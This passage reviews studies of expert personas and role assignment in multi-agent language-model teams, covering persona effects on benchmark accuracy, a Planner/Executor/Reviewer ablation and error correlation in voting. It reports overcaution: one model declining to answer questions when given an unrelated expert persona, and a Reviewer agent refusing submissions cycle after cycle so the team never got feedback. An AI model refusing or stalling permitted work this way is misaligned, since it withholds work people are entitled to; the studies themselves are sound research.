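| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the first of the four differences is statistically significant. It came from the weakest single agent, which fits the earlier finding from Kim and colleagues' group that weaker models gain more from teams. Raising Sol's effort improved its score more than adding a team did, though it cost more and took three times as long.

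Vals AI varied whether agents worked in a team and their level of effort, but left the roles to the lead agents. Both leads had the same short instruction to split, delegate, integrate and verify. Sol's lead split the application into parts within minutes, ran the subagents in parallel and tested the result itself. The Opus lead usually wrote a shared contract for how the parts should fit together, then sent out waves of builders and testers. The Opus team had something close to MetaGPT's documents and division of labour, but its scores did not rise significantly. A single agent already passed about nine tests in ten, so there was little room for improvement.

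Agents can also specialise without assigned roles. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent ruled on each submission. They built their own tools and learned to concentrate on particular kinds of flaw. With the model Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to fixed parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's findings were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient per flaw. Freedom to choose where to search could explain most of the lead, so the experiment doesn't show how much specialising helped.

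The largest recent gain from reorganising a team comes from research mathematics. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, ran GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath benchmark. Independent agents solved eight of them (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%) and a team working in phases solved 18 (78%).

Lattimer and colleagues designed the phased system because members of ordinary teams tend to settle on one line of reasoning and stay there. Their system explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer. Checking is a role in the functional sense, so the result fits the view that roles help when they come with a specific job. But the comparison changed the whole organisation, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the checkers and how much from the wider search. The last two systems also differed by only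 five problems, and the comparison did not vary the agents' personas.

A second test, on the ProgramLab benchmark, used the same ten agents throughout and changed only whether they worked as one group or as separate teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, with gains of up to 13 points.

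## Does an expert persona improve one model's answers?

The simplest explanation for cognitive synergy is that a persona makes each member of a team better at its own subject. This can be tested with one agent by comparing its answers to physics questions with and without "You are a physicist" in the prompt. If the score stays the same, a team of a physicist, a chemist and a historian can't owe its gains to each member being better at its subject. The gains would have to come from something else, such as extra computation, a procedure, or differences between the members' answers. This explanation matters most to Wang and colleagues, who hold that naming a specialist brings out what a model knows, while the other two views don't depend on it.

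### Two early answers

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported large gains in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that it was an excellent maths teacher, and the model replied that it was happy to help. They sampled several replies, kept the one that seemed most in character, and put that exchange before every question. This gave higher accuracy than the question alone on 10 of 12 reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task of joining the last letters of several words.

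Kong and colleagues explain the gain as implicit chain-of-thought prompting: teachers explain, so a model given that role writes out its steps. Their results support this explanation better than the idea that the persona adds expertise. On AQuA, the police officer and farmer personas each scored 59.8%, one question behind the mathematician. Roles unrelated to mathematics therefore produced about six points of the teacher's ten-point gain.

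The lead over "Let's think step by step" also shrank with a majority vote over ten samples, from 9.9 points to 3.1 on AQuA and from 31 to 3.4 on the letters task. The step-by-step prompt won on two of the five tasks tested with voting.

In a much broader test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tried 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects, with nine open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. No role gave a statistically significant improvement over asking the question without a role, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject beat roles that didn't by 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions.

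These results conflict less than they seem to. Many of the 2023 benchmarks needed several steps of reasoning, and the model often skipped steps unless prompted to write them out. Zheng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. If role-play works by getting a model to show its steps, it should help little with recall, and its benefit should shrink as models learn to write out their reasoning unprompted. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke, who worked on the Wharton study below, says of personas that "it matters less today".

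Later work found small, uneven effects. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) found that highly specialised expert personas beat asking the question without a persona in three of four subject groups, but that expert personas did worse overall. *Principled Personas* tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. On many tasks, however, an expert in the wrong field did as well as one in the right field.

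The clearest gains in *Principled Personas* came from expert personas that another model wrote for each question, such as an expert in the properties of the ceiling function. A label that narrow also gives a small hint about the question. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

### Hard questions, asked 25 times

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested six models then in wide use: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered questions from two difficult multiple-choice sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with doctorates in the field score about 65%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and the study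 used 300 of its questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, because answers to hard questions can vary between runs.

On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline for any model, even when the persona matched the subject, such as a "world-class expert" in physics answering physics questions. On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona gave a significant gain for five of the six models, and nine comparisons showed significant losses. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with all five expert personas, including by 8.9 points with the engineer. Expertise is an unlikely cause of these gains, because each persona answered questions from all three subjects and so was often the wrong expert.

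When given an expert persona unrelated to the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in about 10.6 of every 25 trials, usually citing a lack of expertise. Teams that assign roles from a fixed list regardless of the question will always have some agents in this position.

Personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. The study used a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA, and the toddler also lowered GPT-4o's. But the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 points, the only significant gain for any persona on that test. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of the model, though with so many comparisons it could also be chance.

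The system prompt described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the baseline already had a mild persona. This weakens the contrast a little, because the experiment measures only what an expert title adds to general praise.

### Recall, style and refusals

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) studied which kinds of task personas help with. They tested six small open models with 12 personas, eight of them subject experts, and used the ExpertPrompting recipe to write each persona at three lengths. In their main example, apparently with Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

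The paper later compares five of the models. The table gives their MMLU accuracy in per cent. The last column is the average over all 12 personas, regardless of subject.

| Model | No persona | Matched expert | Any persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

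Every model lost accuracy, and the matched expert was on average no better than an arbitrary persona. The two largest losses are more likely to come from scoring errors than from worse recall. With a matched expert, Llama-3.1-8B's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing on a four-option test. A model that had only become worse at recall would still beat guessing, so the persona may have changed the form of the answers and caused the scoring program to misread them. The losses of one to three points on the other models are more believable as real effects.

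Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge model marks from 1 to 10. Long expert personas lowered the marks for mathematics by 0.10 and for coding by 0.65. One question asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Mistral-7B answered correctly (35/36) without a persona, but with the maths persona it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one. Still, both losses could be noise. The loss in mathematics is tiny, and the coding marks for Qwen2.5-7B had error margins of 0.58 without a persona and 1.0 with one.

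The gains were in style and caution. Marks rose for writing, role-play, reasoning (0.40), science and engineering (0.60) and extracting information from a text (0.65). A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, which tests attempts to get round a model's safety training. Longer personas helped more here but hurt more on MMLU.

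Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, which trains a model to imitate its own persona-guided answers and adds a switch that turns this behaviour on only for questions where it seems to help. The switch came on for about 6% of MMLU questions and more than 70% of the safety requests. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B kept its MMLU score and improved on the other tests.

### Two recent reports of gains

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, combined a role with an instruction to think step by step. Across 20 models and seven benchmarks, they report gains of up to 44 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma3-12b on AQuA, where the model scored 67.3% with the role prompt, 23.2% with "Let's think step by step" and 20.9% with a plain prompt. AQuA has five options, so the two lower scores are about what guessing would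 give, although the same model got 86% on school mathematics.

The scoring method may explain this. A program took the first piece of text that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. If the model began by discussing option A, the program could record A as its answer. A role prompt that led the model to state its answer first could then raise its score without improving its reasoning.

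Results were mixed for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On AQuA, GPT-4.1 scored 80.3% with a plain prompt, 82.7% with a role from the experimenters' list and 68.5% with a role it chose itself.

*Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found small gains that are more credible. It tested six open-weight models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, telling them to answer as experts in each subject. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models benefited more. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 0.2 points, while the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gained 0.3, 1.2 and 1.8. If this trend continued, larger models might benefit noticeably. But Zheng and colleagues saw no such trend in the earlier Qwen2.5 family, where none of the 162 roles had much effect on the smaller or the larger model.

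### Why a persona might change the output

One proposed mechanism is that a persona shifts the model's style and what it attends to. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on style directly in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They ran eight models on tasks from logs of real conversations, with and without the role the user had assigned. A judge model scored the answers, and human raters checked a sample of its scores.

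With an expert persona, most models gave answers with more expert detail and more complete procedures. GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 points out of 100 on expert detail and 10.2 on completeness of procedures, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing on expert detail and lost 4.7 points on completeness. Whether the answers were more accurate depended on which model judged them, so the study does not support the claim that personas add knowledge.

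*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* likewise found that expert roles made answers longer and apparently deeper but less clear. The wording of the role also matters. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), judges preferred the work of a model given the role of a "world-class" essayist or translator to that of a "skilled" one in 61.2% of comparisons. These results show a change in how answers read, but no study here measured a change in attention.

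Hu and colleagues suggest a different possible explanation for the losses in recall: a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with retrieving facts. The evidence is indirect. Longer personas caused larger losses, and models trained more to obey system prompts lost more accuracy.

Ji and colleagues' results make this harder to accept. They added precise constraints to the tasks, such as using no commas or ending with a fixed phrase, and checked compliance with a program. Adding a persona cut strict compliance by 17 to 30 points in all eight models, and the drop remained after controlling for answer length. If a persona put the model in a mode of following instructions, compliance should have risen. Perhaps a persona weakens the effect of the other instructions, which would also cause problems in a pipeline where the next agent needs an answer in a set format.

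Zhuang and colleagues propose that a persona works only when the model has a correct idea of the expert and the field. In the smaller Qwen3 models, personas made predictions fluctuate more in the later layers, which they describe as consistent with their hypothesis but not proof of it. Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. Repeating an identical role prompt several times raised Qwen3-8B's score from 76.7% to as much as 81.9%, depending on the language of the prompt, although the repeats add no information about the expert. The gain may come from repetition itself, but the study has no control that repeats a prompt without a persona.

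The last mechanism is imitating ignorance. A persona can't add knowledge to a model, but it might get the model to withhold some. In an early test, ChatGPT as a "math rookie" scored 45.3% on AQuA, eight points lower than with the question alone. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small reasoning models with 1,568 school exam questions. When told only that they were at some stage of education, from kindergarten upwards, the models often wrote in character but still correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions above their supposed level. Their overall accuracy was within a point of their score with no role.

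Two of the three models did hold back when the prompt told them to answer "idk" (I don't know) to anything beyond the role, and their accuracy on questions above the role's level fell to 37% and 43%. Explicitly telling these models to act ignorant therefore works much better than only giving them an ignorant persona. This difference may also explain the Wharton result for o4-mini, another reasoning model, because two of the three low-knowledge prompts described the persona's mistaken beliefs.

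### What an average can hide

A persona that leaves a model's average score unchanged, or lowers it slightly, might still help a team by changing which questions the model gets wrong. Voting doesn't help agents that all make the same mistakes, but if three agents make independent mistakes, personas could lower each one's accuracy from 60% to 58% and the majority would still be right 62% of the time. A test of one agent can't detect this benefit, and *Principled Personas* lists its use of a single persona at a time as a limitation.

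Basil and colleagues found that personas could greatly raise or lower performance on individual questions while barely changing the average. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results.

That second finding is weaker than it looks. If roles had no systematic effect and each gave the model an independent 10% chance of answering correctly, the probability that all 162 would fail is less than one in ten million, so at least one role would nearly always be right. Zheng and colleagues also trained classifiers to pick a good role from the question alone, and these did little better than choosing at random.

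A team doesn't have to pick a role in advance, though, since it can vote on the answers from all of them. Personas then help only if that vote is more accurate than a majority vote without personas. This requires them to make the agents' mistakes more independent than ordinary random sampling does, by enough to outweigh any loss in each agent's accuracy.

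## What changes when the roles are removed and the team is kept

Testing one agent at a time misses how roles affect the way agents work together, such as who checks the work and when the team stops. A role ablation includes these effects, because it deletes the role instructions but keeps the number of agents, their speaking order and the limit on model calls the same. Chan and colleagues ran an early version with 80 questions, comparing identical and distinct judges. Yang and colleagues ran a much larger one in 2026, with up to 1,600 problems per model, and logged what each agent did as well as whether the team was right.

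### A team with a gatekeeper

The team has a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, and the same model plays all three. The Planner breaks the problem into steps, and its prompt forbids it to calculate or give an answer. The Executor follows the plan and produces an answer. The Reviewer criticises the work and decides whether the team submits it.

One pass through the three agents is a cycle, and a team gets at most six:

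1. The Planner, Executor and Reviewer each read the shared history and add a message.
2. If the Reviewer approves, the harness sends the latest answer to an evaluator, a model whose prompt contains the reference answer. If the Reviewer declines, the team starts another cycle with no outside information.
3. The evaluator returns a pass, which ends the run, or a fail with a hint about how to repair the answer.
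4. After a fail, the agents see the verdict and the hint for one cycle.

If the Reviewer never approves, the evaluator grades the team's last answer once, after the sixth cycle.

Yang and colleagues ran the team with three open-weight models in turn: gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B. The models solved competition mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, 1,600 each for gemma-4 and gpt-oss and 400 for Llama. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss also did 574 college science problems from SciBench. Yang and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions because a team that learns its first answer was wrong could guess among the other three options and be right a third of the time.

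They compared four conditions:

- With roles, the agents get the Planner, Executor and Reviewer prompts.
- In the role-free team with feedback, all three agents get the same short prompt, which tells them that they are one of three agents solving the problem together. It also asks each agent for its current best answer and a tag to submit or continue. The third agent's tag decides. After a fail, the verdict and hint appear in the shared history.
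- The role-free team without feedback has the same prompt, but its agents never see a verdict or a hint.
- With enforced roles, each agent has to write in a fixed format. The Planner's format has no field for an answer, and the Reviewer can only accept or reject the Executor's.

### Three solvers in a row

Without roles, the division of labour mostly disappeared. The table gives the percentage of first cycles in which all three agents stated their own final answer.

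| Model | With roles | Role-free, with feedback | Role-free, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| gpt-oss | 12.0 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 87.2 |

Most of the change came from the Planner. It gave an answer in at most 18.3% of first cycles with roles and in at least 88.9% without them. The Executor answered nearly every time in both conditions. So the division of labour depended largely on one prohibition in the Planner's prompt. Without it, gemma-4's Planner and Executor calculated many of the same quantities one after the other.

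This duplication did not make the first submitted answer worse. Gemma-4's first answer was correct on 80.2% of problems with or without roles, and Llama's on 30.8% with roles and 31.6% without. Gpt-oss did better without roles, at 76.3% against 71.3%. This suggests that dividing the work between a planner and a solver did not improve the reasoning. One model played every part, so the Executor could have worked out anything in the plan for itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss gained because its answers vary between attempts, so three full attempts give more chances to be right than one, but they did not test this.

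### Recovering from a wrong answer

The teams differed after a wrong first answer. Recovery is the percentage of runs with a wrong first answer that end with a right one. These are gemma-4's results on Omni-MATH:

| | With roles | Role-free, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Recovery | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| Right at the end | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Submissions per run with a wrong first answer | 1.27 | 3.20 |

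Both teams got 236 of the problems wrong at first. Only the role-free team went on to solve 89 of these, and only the team with roles solved another four. The role-free team also recovered from wrong first answers more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark. Llama's recovery rate on Omni-MATH was 14.7% without roles and 1.4% with them.

The last row of the table suggests the reason. Each failed submission returned a verdict and a hint, but the Reviewer allowed few submissions. 53% of its refusals came before the team had submitted anything. In 84 of gemma-4's 316 runs with a wrong answer, the Reviewer refused in all six cycles, so the agents never learned that they were wrong. Llama's Reviewer did so in 205 of 276 such runs.

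The Reviewer's prompt forbade it to approve an answer in the cycle after a fail, but that rule accounted for only 19% of gemma-4's refusals. In later cycles, when the Reviewer was free to approve, it still refused 75% of the time. The third agent in the role-free team refused 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues think an agent told to criticise will keep finding something to criticise.

An invented exchange about the earlier bakery question shows how this wastes cycles. The Executor answers 12 bags because it has packed the rolls that the shop sold. A strict Reviewer asks for a clearer derivation, the Executor writes one that still ends in 12, and they repeat this until the cycles run out. A team that submits 12 at once gets a fail and a hint to check which rolls go into the bags.

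To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts word for word but had the harness submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. They ran this with gemma-4 on 400 of the Omni-MATH problems and compared this team with two others on the same problems.

| Team | First answer right | Recovery | Right at the end | Verdicts per run with a wrong first answer |
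|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, Reviewer decides | 77.3% | 19.8% | 81.8% | 1.44 |
| Roles, every answer submitted | 76.8% | 61.3% | 91.0% | 4.20 |
| Role-free, with feedback | 79.5% | 54.9% | 90.8% | 3.34 |

Recovery tripled with no change to any prompt, so most of the damage in this setting came from the Reviewer's control over submission. The Planner and Executor instructions did little harm or good. Among the problems that both the forced team and the role-free team first got wrong, each team solved seven that the other did not. These counts are too small to show that the two teams are equally good, but they rule out a gap close to the original one.

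Enforcing the roles had a similar effect to removing them, but for a different reason. The Reviewer accepted more often when it had to fill in a form, and in Llama runs with a wrong first answer, approvals rose from 0.32 to 1.84 per run. Llama's recovery rate rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, close to the role-free team's 14.7%. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss also recovered somewhat more often, but not significantly.

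The Reviewer had real authority, which, according to the third view, should matter more than a title. Here that authority hurt, because the team had free access to a better judge than its own Reviewer. A Reviewer that holds back doubtful answers could be worth having when every check is expensive, as with a laboratory test or a human expert's time. Yang and colleagues didn't measure that trade-off.

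### Limits of the Planner, Executor and Reviewer study

Every recovery in the study depends on an evaluator that has access to the right answer. Few real tasks have such an evaluator, although a good test suite for a program comes close. The run also ends as soon as an answer passes, so a team can't spoil a right answer by revising it, as it could in ordinary use. Both features favour whichever team submits the most answers.

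The hints might also have given answers away. At most 2.3% of failing verdicts contained the reference answer verbatim, and excluding runs with such a verdict hardly changed gemma-4's recovery (59.9% without roles and 21.2% with them). Partial leaks are harder to detect, and Yang and colleagues did not look for them.

The most striking results are exploratory. Yang and colleagues wrote down their main questions before collecting data. The primary one was whether enforcing the roles would affect some models' accuracy more than others', and they found no significant difference. They added the role-free team with feedback and the forced-submission test later, and they ran the forced-submission test once, with one model on one benchmark.

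Teams with roles might also make better use of each verdict. To check, Yang and colleagues took the problems that both teams first got wrong and cut off each role-free run after as many verdicts as the team with roles had received. Recovery was then 0.9 points higher with roles (95% interval −1.4 to +3.3). But about half of the 998 pairs had to tie, because a run cut off after one failed verdict can't recover.

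A scoring defect makes this result less certain. The software graded the last answer a team had submitted but recorded the last answer it held, and the two differed in 17% of the gemma-4 runs that had roles and began with a wrong answer. Grading the held answer instead increases the lead for roles to 2.9 points (interval 0.4 to 5.4), which is statistically significant. Grading the submitted answer but cutting both teams off at the smaller number of verdicts puts the team with roles 0.5 points behind. Roles may therefore bring a small benefit per verdict, but whether one appears depends on which answer is graded and where the teams are cut off.

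Yang and colleagues also had results for a single agent under the same cap on model calls, from an earlier dataset. Gemma-4 alone solved 86.9% of the Omni-MATH problems, more than its team with roles (84.6%), and made 3.2 calls per problem to the team's 6.8. Gpt-oss alone solved 79.0%, about the same as its team with roles (80.3%). The roles therefore didn't produce strong synergy for either model. Gemma-4's role-free team with feedback scored higher than the lone agent, but the two results come from separate experiments, and a fair test would also have to match the number of verdicts.

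### Ablations in which roles added something

Other ablations have found small gains from roles. Some are too small to distinguish from no effect.

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses three agents to check factual claims taken from long answers. The agents have roles such as Critic, News Author and Scientist, can search the web, and vote after two rounds of debate. In the ablation, all agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the version without role-playing gave all three the same role. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on two sets of claims.

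| What was missing | BingCheck, true claims | BingCheck, false claims | FacToolQA, true claims | FacToolQA, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 | 73 | 88 | 67 |
| Distinct roles | 88 | 72 | 87 | 66 |
| Debate | 82 | 64 | 87 | 61 |
| Web search | 84 | 57 | 84 | 48 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that every part contributes, but distinct roles mattered far less than search. BingCheck has only 142 claims, and the published precision and recall imply that the team judged 118 of them correctly both with and without distinct roles. With distinct roles, it caught one more false claim but wrongly rejected one more true one. On the 233 claims of FacToolQA, distinct roles added about three or four correct verdicts.

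Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) report more consistent gains in *Group Perspective Matters*. They study debates among three agents and propose a method, DEAR, in which two small trained controllers decide whose answers each agent reads next and how much randomness it uses when writing its own. They ran both ordinary debate and DEAR with and without personas. The mathematics personas were a rigorous formalist, a creative explorer and a systematic decomposer, and the others were a fact checker, an eliminative reasoner and a careful reader. The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen3-8B in the first four rows and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last four.

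| Test | Questions | Debate, no personas | Debate, personas | DEAR, no personas | DEAR, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 400 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| GSM-Hard (the same with harder numbers) | 400 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 400 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 150 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
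| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 100 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 100 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 100 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

No gap is larger than six questions, and the largest in percentage terms, on AIME, is two problems out of 30. But all 16 comparisons favour the personas, which would be very unlikely if they had no effect. Across the four tests, personas in ordinary debate helped Qwen3-8B answer 18 more questions correctly out of 1,350 (1.3 points) and Claude 11 more out of 330 (3.3 points). This is some of the better evidence that role texts can help a debate. Using different models instead of different personas usually helped more, though part of that gain could come from bringing in stronger models.

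Choosing roles well may matter too. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) describes a system with a trained component that picks a role for each agent. With roles picked at random instead, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.4% on GSM-Hard and from 89.8% to 85.9% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. The HumanEval percentages are consistent with a test of 128 problems, which would make the drop five problems. Random roles also cut the cost on GSM-Hard by about a third, so the two versions did not use the same amount of computation. Every agent still had a role, so the test can't show whether having no roles would have been worse.

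The largest gain came from changing the model as well as the prompt. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) first changed only the role labels of a team answering 200 MuSiQue questions, and found no reliable improvement over having no roles. They then derived roles from records of earlier runs, grouping agents' turns by what they did and whether this tended to lead to useful evidence and a right answer. They wrote an instruction for each group and trained the model to follow these instructions. The resulting team answered 31.5% of MuSiQue questions exactly right, compared with 20.0% for a team without roles. Teams with handwritten, random or shuffled roles did no better than the team without roles.

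This supports Liu and colleagues' claim that a role needs some basis in what agents do. However, their training also rewarded each useful turn separately, and the comparison teams' training apparently did not. Some of the 11.5 points may come from this better training signal, which a team could have without named roles.

### What else can differ between the two teams

A comparison of roles can still go wrong in several ways when the number of calls, or even the number of tokens, is matched. The studies above include examples of most of these.

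**Information.** Deleting a role prompt can also cut off information that the agent receives. In Yang and colleagues' system, the role prompts contained the slot for the evaluator's feedback, so replacing them with a generic prompt would have removed the feedback too. Without feedback, the role-free Gemma-4 team recovered from only 5.1% of wrong first answers, against 22.2% for the team with roles, and it repeated one answer throughout in 84.5% of its unsuccessful runs. The team with roles finished with 54 more problems right out of 1,600. The effect reverses when the role-free team also gets feedback, so an experimenter who ran only the first comparison would have wrongly concluded that roles help a team correct its mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to list every input that each version of a prompt receives, and to call two conditions matched only if the lists are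 the same.

MAD-Fact has a similar problem because Ning and colleagues wrote role descriptions that encourage searching. The News Author, for example, tends "to search rather than jump to conclusions". Replacing such roles could change how often the agents look things up, and so what they know when they vote.

**Longer or better-tuned prompts.** Wu and colleagues' personas are short lists of methods. The systematic decomposer is told to split the problem into independent parts, solve each one and check that the results fit together. The careful reader is told to watch for words such as "always" and "most likely". Agents without personas got a default prompt, so the gain may come from the advice in the personas, as it may have for Gu and colleagues' specialists. Prompts can also be tuned unevenly. When Yang and colleagues moved from mathematics to science, they adapted four of the role prompts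 but not the role-free prompt. The team with roles still lost, so uneven tuning can't explain that result, but it could easily explain a win for roles.

**Answer formats.** The role-free prompt in Yang and colleagues' study asked every agent for its current best answer, and every agent gave one. Part of the apparent collapse of the division of labour therefore comes from agents following that instruction. The measure also depends on what counts as an answer. If any "therefore" or "= 24" counts, the team with roles collapses in 33% to 89% of first cycles, depending on the model, though still less often than the role-free team. Tran and Kiela's prompts differ in a similar way. Their generic workers had to return only what the subtask called for, without the kind of analysis that the role workers wrote.

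**Single runs.** Yang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, but outputs still varied on a shared server. Their two role-free teams had identical prompts until the first verdict, yet gemma-4's first verdict differed between them on 102 of 1,598 problems. When they repeated the SciBench comparison of recovery with and without roles, the p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.052, crossing the usual 0.05 threshold. In MAD-Fact, the complete system's F1 score for false claims on FacToolQA is 67 in one table and 66 in another, a difference as large as the reported effect of removing the roles.

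In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained three answer-writing agents and three critics separately from one small model, and compared this team with one made up of copies of a single writer and a single critic. Over ten runs each, the separately trained team averaged 41.9% on five mathematics tests and the copies 41.3%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.17). Judging by their standard errors, if the true gap is 0.6 points, the worse team would score higher in almost a third of comparisons that used a single run of each. Reliably detecting that gap would take around 30 runs of each team.

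**Model judges.** Yang and colleagues asked a strong model to judge whether the agents had divided the work in a sample of first cycles. The judge did not see whether the answer was right, but it could still work out which team had roles because the researchers had only renamed the role words in the transcripts. It may therefore have found a division of labour because it expected one, and the researchers treat its verdicts only as a second opinion. The evaluator was also gpt-oss-120b, one of the three models under study, and a model may be too lenient towards mistakes it would make itself. Having the reference answer reduces that risk, but a judge that rates open-ended work has no reference answer to check against.

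**Dropped failures.** In the team with enforced roles, an agent that broke the required format had to try again, and some runs ended without a result after too many attempts. The effect of enforcement on final accuracy depends on how those runs are counted. The next table shows this effect in percentage points relative to ordinary role prompts.

| Model | Runs that never finished | Change if they count as wrong | Change if they are left out |
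|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 8.0% | −2.3 | +1.9 |
| gpt-oss | 9.9% | −0.5 | +3.6 |
| Llama-3.3 | 17.0% | +1.8 | +4.5 |

Every model gains significantly when the broken runs are left out. When they are counted as wrong, gemma-4 loses significantly and the other two models show no clear change. Yang and colleagues had committed to counting them as wrong before they saw any data. They had also stopped an earlier attempt after 121 runs, when they noticed that 74% of the rejected messages had not broken a role. Those messages had been cut off at the model's limit on output length, so the software could not read their format. The researchers doubled the limit and started again. Otherwise the experiment would have appeared to show that enforcing roles lowers accuracy, when the cause was the length limit.

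## Do agents with different personas produce different answers?

A team gains more from voting when its members' mistakes overlap less. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If the agents instead give one shared answer on 80% of the questions and answer independently on the rest, voting helps only on the remaining 20%, and the team's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 64.8%, or about 61%.

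Agents can differ without making different errors. They may put the same reasoning into different words, or suggest different ideas for an open-ended question. Varied ideas can help in brainstorming, but a team that votes on answers benefits only if its members make different errors. Many studies of persona diversity measure wording or ideas, so they can't show whether a team would get more questions right.

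### What shared errors cost

The usual measure of shared errors is a correlation. It is 1 if two agents fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if one agent's failures don't help us predict the other's. In the example above it is 0.8.

Correlation alone doesn't determine the team's score. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) has a formula for three agents with the same chance $P$ of being wrong, where $P$ varies from question to question:

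$$\Pr(\text{at least two wrong}) = m^2(3 - 2m) + 3v(1 - 2m) - 2k$$

Here $m$ is the average of $P$, $v$ is its variance and $k$ measures how skewed its distribution is. When agents find the same questions hard, $v$ is large, which usually hurts a team whose members are right more often than not but can help one whose members are usually wrong. For example, if each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time when their errors are independent and 40% when they always agree.

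*CuriousTogether* (2026) proves that a team which averages its members' answers has an error equal to the members' average error minus a diversity term that is never negative. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that diverse agents strictly outperform any single agent. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two agents guess 10 and 14. Their average, 12, has a squared error of 4, which is lower than the members' average of 8 but higher than the first agent's error of 0. The proof guarantees at most weak synergy, and only for answers that can be averaged.

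### Do personas change the errors?

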